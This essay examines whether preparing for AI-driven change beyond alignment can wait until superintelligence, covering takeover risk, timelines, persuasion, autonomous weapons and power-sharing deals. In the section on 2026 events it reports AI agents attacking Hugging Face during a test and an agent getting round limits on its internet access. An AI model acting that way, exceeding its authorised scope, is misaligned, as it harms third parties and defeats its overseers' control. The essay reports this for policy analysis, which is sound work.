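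Others are much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, who runs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Extinction is narrower than takeover, but if *m* were in that range, other preparation would keep at least 92% of its value. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research, and people who agree with him can hardly argue that only alignment needs work.

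The formula also lets us compare the two kinds of work. Let *F* be the value of a future without a takeover. Alignment work that lowers *m* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × *F*. Preparation that makes that future better by a fraction *s* adds (1 − *m*) × *s* × *F*. At *m* = 0.5, the two are equal when *s* is 2%. At *m* = 0.9, other preparation would have to improve that future by 10% to match a one-percentage-point reduction in takeover risk. A high risk of takeover is therefore a good reason to put more people on alignment, but whether the next person should join them also depends on how much that person could achieve on each problem.

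### Outcomes between control and takeover

In the dilemma, superintelligence is either aligned or takes over, but Carlsmith describes several other outcomes. Rogue AI systems might control only part of civilisation. Or developers might "handle" the alignment problem without solving it, by building superintelligent agents they can safely use only for certain tasks, such as mathematical research, or only under severe restrictions. In the first case, people outside the rogue systems' control would still need working governments and probably some way of dealing with the AI. In the second, people could use superintelligence for mathematics but might not be able to use it for advice on how to share power.

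Partial alignment could also be hard to recognise. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. People can mostly judge and correct the output of models weaker than themselves, but stronger models will supply more and more of the feedback that shapes the next generation. He thinks the companies' plans might work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly told Transformer that researchers are still working in "easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman.

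If Irving is right, people might get AI that is reliable only when they can check its results. They could test a drug the AI designed, but they might not find out for decades whether its advice on a new constitution was sound. Answers to many post-alignment problems would be similarly hard to check.

There may also never be a point when anyone can announce that alignment is solved. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* discusses the view that alignment resembles geopolitical stability or a happy marriage, which people have to keep maintaining. A reader replied that a system able to maintain it competently would count as a solution. That seems fair, but people waiting for aligned superintelligence still need some way to tell that it has arrived, and on this view they may never get a clear signal.

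Premise 1 also assumes that other preparation has no effect on *m*. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Transformer also cites, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. If a treaty lowered *m* from 0.50 to 0.45, a good future would become five percentage points more likely, and all other preparation would keep 55% of its value instead of 50%.

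Christiano gave an example on the podcast that Constantin reports. He thinks the companies' security is so weak that if they slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve, so companies that want to be able to slow down when they see danger have to start improving security well before then. This work requires the skills of security engineers and, if governments are to enforce it, of officials, even if one could call it alignment work.

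An agreement between countries would probably take longer. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about when an intelligence explosion might come, agree that the US should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Rodriguez and Cox summarise a July 2026 interview in which Kokotajlo described a plan for the US and China to agree on a slowdown. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The slowdown might give researchers time to solve alignment, but governments would have to cope with mass unemployment at the same time.

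### Being able to solve a problem and being allowed to

Premise 2 is that an aligned superintelligence can solve the other problems. The case for it is good, at least for dangers that come from a lack of knowledge or technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) agrees with Bostrom that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, such as engineered viruses. It concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to make people safer only if the risk from AI is large compared with the other risks combined.

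Some problems may be hard even for a superintelligence, or at least hard for us to train one to solve. Dickens argues that philosophy is unusually hard to teach to AI because people don't know how to grade the answers. He says experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but it is less clear that they can tell whether Kant is better than Hume. The problems Dickens has in mind need better philosophy than either of them produced. An AI might become a great philosopher without people grading its work, but people would then have to decide whether to believe it.

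The larger gap in premise 2 is that finding a solution doesn't bring the authority to carry it out. Carlsmith defines the benefits of superintelligence as the good things it could do for people if it tried and if they let it. He points out that regulations can stop AI from building houses, just as they stop humans. His definition of success requires only that some humans could get the benefits if they chose. People would still have solved alignment in his sense if they could have used superintelligence to cure cancer but never did, or if a totalitarian regime used it mainly for bad ends.

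Suppose a superintelligence designs a system to detect engineered viruses by sampling the air in every large airport. Even if the design is perfect, somebody still has to pay for the equipment, change the privacy laws of dozens of countries and persuade governments to share their results. An intent-aligned AI can calculate the costs and draft the laws, but it can't pass them.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that a superintelligence would be persuasive enough to obtain whatever permission it needed. But Carlsmith counts manipulating people among the behaviours that make an AI rogue, unless its users or designers intended it. An aligned AI would have to rely on honest argument, which people can reject. People could instead give the AI the authority to act without their approval. Carlsmith doesn't regard a voluntary transfer of power as a loss of control, but he says it can still be bad,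 and solving alignment in his sense doesn't mean that people should be comfortable with it.

The physicist Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, along with the lower barriers to building dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI goes rogue. He also worries that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. An AI that can design a virus detector for a health ministry can probably design a virus that evades it for somebody else, and an intent-aligned AI will do either if the person in charge of it asks.

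## Decisions that come before AI can advise well

Premise 3, that superintelligence arrives before people must decide on the problems they have left to it, is most likely to fail for problems that AI creates. For each of these problems, we need to know when AI can cause it, when people have to decide what to do about it, and when AI can give advice on it that people have good reason to trust. If a problem forces a decision soon after it appears, it matters a great deal how long the gap is between AI that can cause the problem and AI that can give such advice.

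### Which abilities arrive first

Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever earned a good score. This works best when a computer can score the attempts easily and reliably. For example, a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, whether a mathematical proof is valid, or whether a cyberattack breaks into a practice network. A model can practise such tasks millions of times without anyone reading its answers.

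In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe a 2025 update to their International AI Safety Report, which found striking gains where people can easily verify the answers. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, the best systems went from solving about 10% to about 25% within the year. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

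Political judgement has no such score. Suppose a company wants to train a model to advise governments on whether to accept a ceasefire. Nobody sees what would have happened if a government had chosen differently. The consequences unfold over years, and people disagree about whether they are good. The company could ask experienced diplomats to grade the advice, but the model would then learn to give advice that diplomats find convincing. That may be useful, but it gives the model no obvious way to become much wiser than the diplomats.

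The measures people use to track AI progress have the same bias. Timothy B. Lee wrote in the newsletter Understanding AI in April 2026 that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, unlike much of the work people do. He was discussing a well-known measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, which reduces "the need for sensible value judgments". None involves dealing with other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few include a penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure reveals almost nothing. That seems too strong, because AI that can write software matters a great deal whatever else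 it can do. But a government negotiating a treaty has rivals, a limited budget and few chances to undo an error, so the measure leaves out most of what makes its decisions hard.

Geoffrey Irving told the podcast host Reed that his largest uncertainty is whether models will stay much better at easily verified tasks than at "fuzzy" ones, which need judgement, intuition and long-term planning. He thinks people give this possible bottleneck too much weight, and that scientific thought relies heavily on rules of thumb rather than explicit step-by-step reasoning. If he is right, a model that can do original research has probably also learned some general judgement.

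Developers can also score some kinds of political judgement during training. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training a model on data in chronological order. It would read everything up to 2015, predict the events of 2016, and learn from its errors before moving on. They admit that this exact method might be difficult and ineffective. A model with a good forecasting record would still help a minister who wants to know whether sanctions are likely to work, and the record would give the minister a reason to trust its forecast. But the method can't test predictions about policies the government rejected, or determine which outcomes are worth wanting. Political judgement will therefore probably lag behind coding and mathematics, though it is hard to say by how much.

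### Philosophy is harder still

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, has pressed what he calls the argument from philosophical difficulty, which he wrote up under that name in 2019. A good long-term future, he thinks, depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and people find those questions hard. He listed the ways in which it could still go well:

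- People answer the important questions beforehand and build the answers into AI.
- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program AI to do it.
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before people settle space, and thinks for a long time.
- AI systems protect the users who care about these questions until somebody answers them.

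Dai thinks it will be hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong, because developers are competing and it is difficult to get everyone to cooperate. His argument concerns AI that is otherwise well behaved, so it challenges people who would leave everything but alignment until later.

A commenter on an essay about post-alignment problems gave the natural reply that if humans can make progress on a question, human-level AI should be able to as well. In the commenter's view, a superintelligence might be worse at philosophy than at tasks that are easier to grade, but it would almost by definition be better at philosophy than any human alive.

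That is probably right about superintelligence. The definition requires AI to exceed the best humans at *almost* every intellectual task, so philosophy could be an exception, but it would be surprising if it stayed out of reach for long. The reply is weaker as a defence of premise 3, because it addresses only whether good philosophical help will come eventually, while Dai's difficulty is also about what people do in the meantime. If AI becomes an excellent machine-learning researcher before it becomes a good philosopher, developers can use it to build far more powerful systems while the philosophical questions are still open. The commenter partly agreed, and found the lag worrying for the period before superintelligence.

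People may soon have to decide on the moral status of AI systems, before AI can advise them well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers to build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing or agreeing whether they are sentient, and think governments may soon have to decide on laws to protect them. Today's AI would be a poor adviser on this, regardless of its intelligence, because developers have commercial reasons to train it to give particular answers. A company that sells AI companions has a reason to make them act as if they had feelings. A company that sells AI workers has a reason to train them to deny that they are sentient, or to say that they like serving people. An official who asks such a system whether it has interests may mostly learn how its developer trained it.

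### Public debate and seizures of power

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the disruption of public reasoning and an attempt to seize power as examples of problems that can arrive before AI can manage them.

AI could easily learn to run an election campaign years before it can give good advice on laws restricting AI in campaigns. Developers can measure how well an AI persuades people. An advertiser knows within hours whether people clicked, and can try another version the same day. MacAskill and Moorhouse put yearly spending on propaganda at perhaps ten billion dollars and on digital advertising at hundreds of billions, so there is plenty of money for improving AI at persuasion. Regulating persuasion is much harder to practise. A parliament that wants to restrict AI in election campaigns has to define manipulation, weigh the rule against free speech and guess how it will affect elections that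 haven't happened.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the disruption could make people stubborn, as well as leading them to believe more falsehoods. Someone who knows that AI can argue convincingly for anything has a reason to ignore every convincing argument, including the sound ones, just as people who know about deepfakes can dismiss a genuine photograph. As a result, even if a trustworthy AI adviser arrived in time, few people might listen to it.

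MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think this is the most likely result, and they expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with the AI model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that the model succeeded mainly because it could cite relevant facts. This is good evidence against the idea that AI will become able to mislead before it becomes able to inform. But people adopt the two uses at different speeds. A campaign can start using a persuasive model as soon as it is available, while a fact-checking system has to earn people's trust, which they think may require a long track record.

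Timing matters even more when people might use AI to seize power because, as in the earlier coup example, they need only AI of intermediate ability. If an army buys armed drones controlled by AI, for instance, someone must decide whose orders the drones obey and which orders they refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if it is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that might violate the Constitution. How sure must it be before it refuses? The army needs an answer before it deploys the drones, which it could do long before superintelligence exists. If the answer is bad, a superintelligence could presumably explain the mistake later, but by then the people who exploited it may control both the drones and the superintelligence.

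Constitutional lawyers and military officers seem to know enough to write tolerable rules on this question without a superintelligent adviser, perhaps with help from today's models. That is a reason to write the rules now.

### What people had to decide in 2026

OpenAI has already had to make some of these decisions. In July 2026 a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's scale of cyber ability (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it started giving selected organisations a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it kept the full abilities for a small group of testers.

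After an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). By 28 September it had also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

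On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. On 25 September the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue*, 2026). Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026) describes it as a way for the companies to police themselves. Signing was voluntary, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

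It is unclear what part AI advice played in any of this. Staff at AI companies use their own models constantly, so some of them probably asked one for help, but using a model to draft a memo is very different from relying on its judgement about whether to release another model. One documented use is measuring progress. Anthropic said in September that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Such figures matter to a debate about slowing down, so AI is already helping to produce evidence for these decisions, whoever makes them.

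An AI adviser would have suited some parts of these decisions better than others. Testers can find out whether a model stays within its authorised scope, and AI can help them run the tests. But there is no quick way to score judgements about how much risk is acceptable, whether a rival will release something similar anyway, or whether a voluntary accord makes a binding law more or less likely.

Most of these decisions were reversible, which is a point in favour of waiting. OpenAI could resume training, governments can replace a voluntary accord with a law, and a dialogue commits its participants to little. Mediocre advice now does limited harm if people can correct their mistakes once they have better advice. Premise 3 therefore matters most for decisions that are both early and hard to reverse. Releasing a model with dangerous abilities may be one of these, because people can use it to do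 damage before the developer withdraws it.

### How long the interval may be

The best recent evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR published its findings on 5 November, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the newsletter writer thezvi, covers them at length. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

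METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster. He added that, according to METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

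On the same day, METR published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. The review found that the public version "overall understates" how much acceleration was under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders who relied on that version would therefore have overestimated how much time they had. People with better information were surprised too. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

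The findings are much less informative about when AI will be a good adviser. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR was even less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-specified tasks, according to a German translation of its text in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

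This uncertainty could make a large difference. Suppose that, at the old pace, AI good enough to run a dangerous persuasion campaign would appear in two years, and AI good enough to advise on regulating it in six. If both abilities improve twice as fast, they appear in one year and three, and the interval shrinks from four years to two. With METR's other figures, it shrinks to about three years (at 1.3 times) or 16 months (at 3 times). But if only the well-specified skills improve twice as fast and judgement improves at the old pace, the dangerous AI appears in one year and the advice still takes six, so the interval grows to five years. The starting dates are invented, but the calculation shows that faster progress can lengthen the interval as well as shorten it.

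Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have the same limitation. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards a system by March 2028 that can advance research on deep learning and alignment. If it succeeds, an intelligence explosion might begin around then, but an automated AI researcher need not be good at treaties. In late June 2026, Irving expected full superintelligence in two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. He also told Reed that it could take 10 to 20 years, and that he hopes it will.

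Others expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the median expert's date for AGI at 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives before 2100.

For problems that arrive before superintelligence, a slower forecast weakens the case for deferral. If AI can already mislead voters and attack computer networks, and superintelligence is 15 years away, people have 15 years of decisions to make without it. A fast intelligence explosion shortens the wait but leaves less time for each decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century's events compressed into a decade. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert,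 who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different and riskier course.

### Postponing the decision until advice is ready

A defender of premise 3 can reply that people need not decide early if they can postpone the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this. For example, they propose an international agreement not to send probes to settle places beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. People would then have time to use superintelligence to work out how to govern space settlement before it starts.

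Space settlement shows why postponing a decision can be valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending out 10 billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every galaxy within reach, at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Each probe could carry the information and machinery to start a new civilisation. Nobody could catch up with probes that fast, and whoever settled a star system first could probably defend it against latecomers. A launch could therefore settle who owns much of the universe, with no chance to reconsider. Humanity would lose very little by comparison if it waited, since most of the journeys would take billions of years anyway.

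Postponement works in this case because nothing happens until somebody launches, and nobody can yet. Public reasoning is different because AI systems are already persuading people, so a parliament that puts off the question in effect chooses to leave AI persuasion unregulated for now. With a seizure of power, the plotters choose the date and have strong reason to act before their opponents get good advice. The release of dangerous models is an intermediate case. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, but this would delay the danger only until a less cautious developer released something similar. A wider delay needs agreement among developers, and probably among governments.

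People can also shorten the interval by making good advice available sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting high-quality data on a subject and preparing well-defined questions, so that AI can help with it as soon as it is able. They think gaining even a few months could be enough for the help to arrive before the problem does.

Either approach requires work before superintelligence exists. Governments would have to agree on the moratorium before anyone could launch a probe, and few officials regard settling other stars as a practical matter. Still, an important part of the deferral argument holds, because agreeing to wait is a much smaller task than agreeing how to divide up the galaxies, and people could leave the larger task until they have better advisers.

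The moratorium would also need a way to end. Somebody would have to judge when AI's advice on space had become good enough to act on, and people find that kind of advice hard to evaluate. If lifting the ban takes widespread approval, a few governments that distrust the advice or gain from the delay might keep it in force indefinitely. Humanity would then never settle other star systems, even though the ban was meant to be temporary.

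## Opportunities that close before superintelligence arrives

A problem can arise long after superintelligence and still depend on what people did before it. Two countries that quarrel over an asteroid's minerals in 2045 may both have superintelligent advisers, but they could be arguing about a treaty that diplomats wrote in the 2020s. Premise 3, that superintelligence arrives before people must decide, then fails even though the advisers are there in time for the quarrel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons why some opportunities to prepare close early. Precedents become hard to change, some preparation takes years, and rivals may agree to share power only while none of them knows who will end up with it.

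### Rules for weapons and space

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human approving each strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the norms governments settle on now could affect how far countries build up drone armies later. A government without a drone army gives up little by accepting a limit. Once it and its neighbour have each bought a million drones and retrained their officers to rely on them, giving the drones up is dangerous, and a better-drafted treaty doesn't by itself remove the danger.

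Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. In September 2026 the members agreed on a non-binding framework, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that the conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November therefore produced only a pledge of further talks. A group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

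This opportunity is still open but may not stay open for long. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to activists, some armies have already made limited use of drones that can strike targets independently. If Geoffrey Irving's forecast is right, superintelligence will arrive at about the same time as the experts' recommendations. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. That makes early rules hard to get, but it would also make a good rule hard to repeal. A country could still leave the treaty or ignore it.

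The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other part of space as their territory, is the best example of an early rule that lasted. The US and the Soviet Union accepted it two years before the first Moon landing, when neither could be sure of getting there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. But nobody has yet been able to make money from land on the Moon, so no country has been strongly tempted to break the rule.

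MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on space by around 2027. In late 2026, most of the visible work was on narrower matters. A UN expert group with a mandate until 2028 was drafting recommendations on contact points for satellite operators and on sharing orbital data, according to WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union adopted its first resolution on lunar exploration, which calls for more technical studies of radio links on and around the Moon (Global Times, *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration*, 2026). The UN space committee's talks on space resources come closest to the question of who may own what in space. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 September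 as the first of six planned.

Governments don't expect to need those rules soon. A draft Russian decree puts the development of lunar and asteroid resources after 2036, according to TASS's *Russia may begin exploration and development of Moon resources after 2036*. But diplomats are discussing the rules now, and a country will bargain differently once it has mines on an asteroid.

Deep-sea mining suggests that once a resource is worth taking, such rules might make taking it riskier without stopping a powerful country that stayed outside the agreement. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put the minerals of the deep seabed under an international authority, but the US never ratified the convention. After an order by President Trump in April 2025, the US government created its own process for giving companies permits to mine the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The Legal 500's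 *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes mounting legal risks for companies that use that process.

A country with a large lead in AI might care even less about legal risk, but MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that space law would influence other countries. If international law clearly forbids any one country from seizing the Solar System's resources, the others are more likely to intervene while they are still strong enough. An early rule could help them agree on when to act, which would be hard to work out after the seizure has begun.

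### Which delays a superintelligence could shorten

Some preparation takes a long time. A superintelligence could draft a treaty in seconds, check it against existing law and design ways to verify that countries comply, but countries that didn't want binding rules held up the talks in Geneva, as did procedure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already judged the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiating such rules. Russian objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, called diplomats "very slow," and negotiators spent hours overnight arguing over a handful of words.

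A superintelligence might find wording acceptable to Russia faster than human diplomats could, and perhaps a concession on some other subject that would win Russia over. But it could not make Russia want the treaty, and parliaments would still have to ratify the result.

How long a treaty takes determines how late people can start on it. If the Geneva talks produce a treaty in 2028, it will have taken 14 years. People who want a comparable treaty by 2040, Ege Erdil's median date for full automation, would have to start in 2026, or in 2033 if AI halved the time. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, they should have started in 2015. Halving the time would move that date to 2022, but the AI available then could not have done so. A late arrival date therefore justifies waiting only if it leaves more time than the treaty needs.

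Terms of office are a different kind of delay because a superintelligence has no obvious way to shorten them. Americans elect a president on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office in January 2029 for four years. If Irving is right that superintelligence will arrive by mid-2029, it will arrive under either the current president or the next one, and voters have one more chance to influence who that is. A superintelligence that judged the president unfit could say so if anyone asked, but the president would have considerable control over who could ask and what happened next.

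Company leaders can in principle be replaced faster, though MacAskill and Moorhouse note that finding a replacement can take months or years. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to replace him, but it had not won over the people it needed. Winning that support takes time and would be harder if the chief executive already controlled a superintelligence.

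This delay matters because different people would use the same AI for different ends. One leader might want to share its benefits widely, while another might want to stay in power. The deferral argument doesn't work for the choice of leader, because the leader will decide what to do with the superintelligence.

Officials also need time to learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask us to imagine the technological change of the past century happening as it did, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Trying to keep up with a tenfold acceleration would be roughly like that. If an official needs 500 hours of study to judge advice on AI and international law, and can study ten hours a week, learning enough would take nearly a year. In that year the world would go through about ten years of change at the old pace.

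An AI tutor could make those 500 hours much more productive, which is probably the best reply from those who favor deferral. But even if a tutor cut the training to 100 hours, an official who started when the crisis did would spend ten weeks learning while two years' worth of events went by. Officials who already had the background could use those weeks to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse want officials to start training now for this reason, and they would lose little by doing so even if superintelligence came late.

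### Dividing the prize before anyone has won it

Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. They say both would agree because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything.

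Whether this is true depends on how much a side values additional resources. Let *x* be its share, from 0 to 1, and let *u*(*x*) be how much it values that share. It compares *u*(0.2) with

0.2 × *u*(1) + 0.8 × *u*(0).

The argument works only if resources have diminishing returns. If value is linear, so that twice the resources are twice as good, the guarantee and the gamble are both worth 0.2, and the side has no reason to prefer the deal. If value is the square root of the share, so that four times the resources are only twice as good, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is still worth 0.2.

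With square-root value, the side that has a 20% chance would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, because √0.04 is 0.2. Its rival, with an 80% chance, would want at least 64%. They could agree on any division between these limits, and 32% of everything is left for them to bargain over. This amount shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left to bargain over |
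|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the winner has no incentive to share once superintelligence exists. On these assumptions, much of that incentive disappears earlier, when one side pulls clearly ahead.

People seem to value extra wealth less as they get richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use an index of relative risk aversion of 1.4. Linear value has an index of 0 and square-root value an index of 0.5, so ordinary people would be far more willing to make a deal than the table implies. If the loser kept 1% of resources and the winner got the rest, someone with an index of 1.4 and a 20% chance of winning would prefer any guaranteed share above about 1.6%.

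But that index describes how people value income, and the people who make this deal may want something else. A leader who wants to spread a religion or an ideology as widely as possible might value every galaxy equally. Someone determined to be the sole ruler might see 20% of the world as hardly better than nothing. Such leaders could still gain from a deal if racing wastes resources. If sabotage and accidents destroyed a quarter of the resources, a 20% chance of winning the rest would be worth only 15% of the original total, and even a leader who valued every galaxy equally would prefer a guaranteed 16%.

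A deal also requires both sides to be realistic about their chances. If the value of a share grows with its square root and nothing is lost in the race, a US and a China that each expect an 80% chance of winning will each demand at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both. Under the same assumptions, two equally confident rivals can make a deal only if each puts its own chance below about 71%. Governments that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars trying to win may well be more confident than that.

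### What could make the winner keep its promise

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that such a deal could be binding "in principle at least", but making it binding in practice would be harder. A country usually keeps a treaty partly because breaking it would bring retaliation, and the only country with superintelligence might have little reason to fear that.

One answer is to have AI enforce the treaty. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how this might work. Both countries would align all their military and police AI systems and robots with the treaty, and those systems would stop anyone from building others that were not loyal to it. If the US then won the race and its president ordered an invasion of China, the American drones would refuse. Each country would need to verify that the other's systems had these goals, which would require researchers to understand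 how AI systems work internally much better than they do today.

The timing is difficult, however. The two countries would have to install these systems after AI had become reliable enough to trust with the treaty, but before either was so far ahead that it no longer wanted one. In a fast intelligence explosion, there might be only a few months between those points, or one side might pull ahead first. This plan depends on aligned AI, so a defender of deferral can fairly say that it makes alignment more important. But the countries would also need to have settled beforehand the treaty's terms and who may inspect which systems, and a superintelligence can't restore the earlier uncertainty about who would win.

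Countries could also rely less on promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain spread across democratic countries. A country leading in AI that runs some of its systems abroad, or needs foreign parts, has to consider what its partners would do if it broke its word. This would stop working if the leading country learned to make everything at home, which superintelligence might well help it do. Still, the arrangement could protect the partners during the dangerous early period. Governments would have to start well before then because chip factories take years to build.

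The case for acting early is stronger within a single country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that virtually everyone in the US might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize complete control of the government. Later, the people who expect to gain from such a seizure will resist limits on themselves. For now, no such group controls the courts, officials and soldiers who enforce the law, so Americans could pass binding limits without waiting for AI that can enforce a treaty.

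### Whether early choices last

Someone can accept all of this and still think early agreements will make little difference in the long run. A treaty might shape a decade or two and then fade as governments and values change. People who care about the very long term often call this "washing out". *Visualizations of the significance* illustrates the idea by comparing two things Oslo could buy one winter, flu vaccines for all its residents or snow sculptures in its parks. The vaccines do more good, but the world soon returns to roughly the path it would have followed anyway.

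MacAskill wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* in reply to this objection. He looks for effects that could easily have gone the other way, that last for a large part of civilisation's future, and that predictably make that future better or worse. The concept is close to lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse once established. MacAskill adds that an effect can persist even when reversal is possible, since a ruler might be able to change the system but never do so.

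He accepts that history has been in constant flux so far, but compares it to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles. Rulers have lost control because they died, because their successors had different values, and because rivals, new inventions or disasters upset their plans. Advanced AI could weaken each of these causes. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check whether its successors had drifted from its goals. Leaders might live indefinitely as digital minds or through medicine, and might choose the values of the beings who come after them. Whoever settled other star systems first could probably keep them indefinitely.

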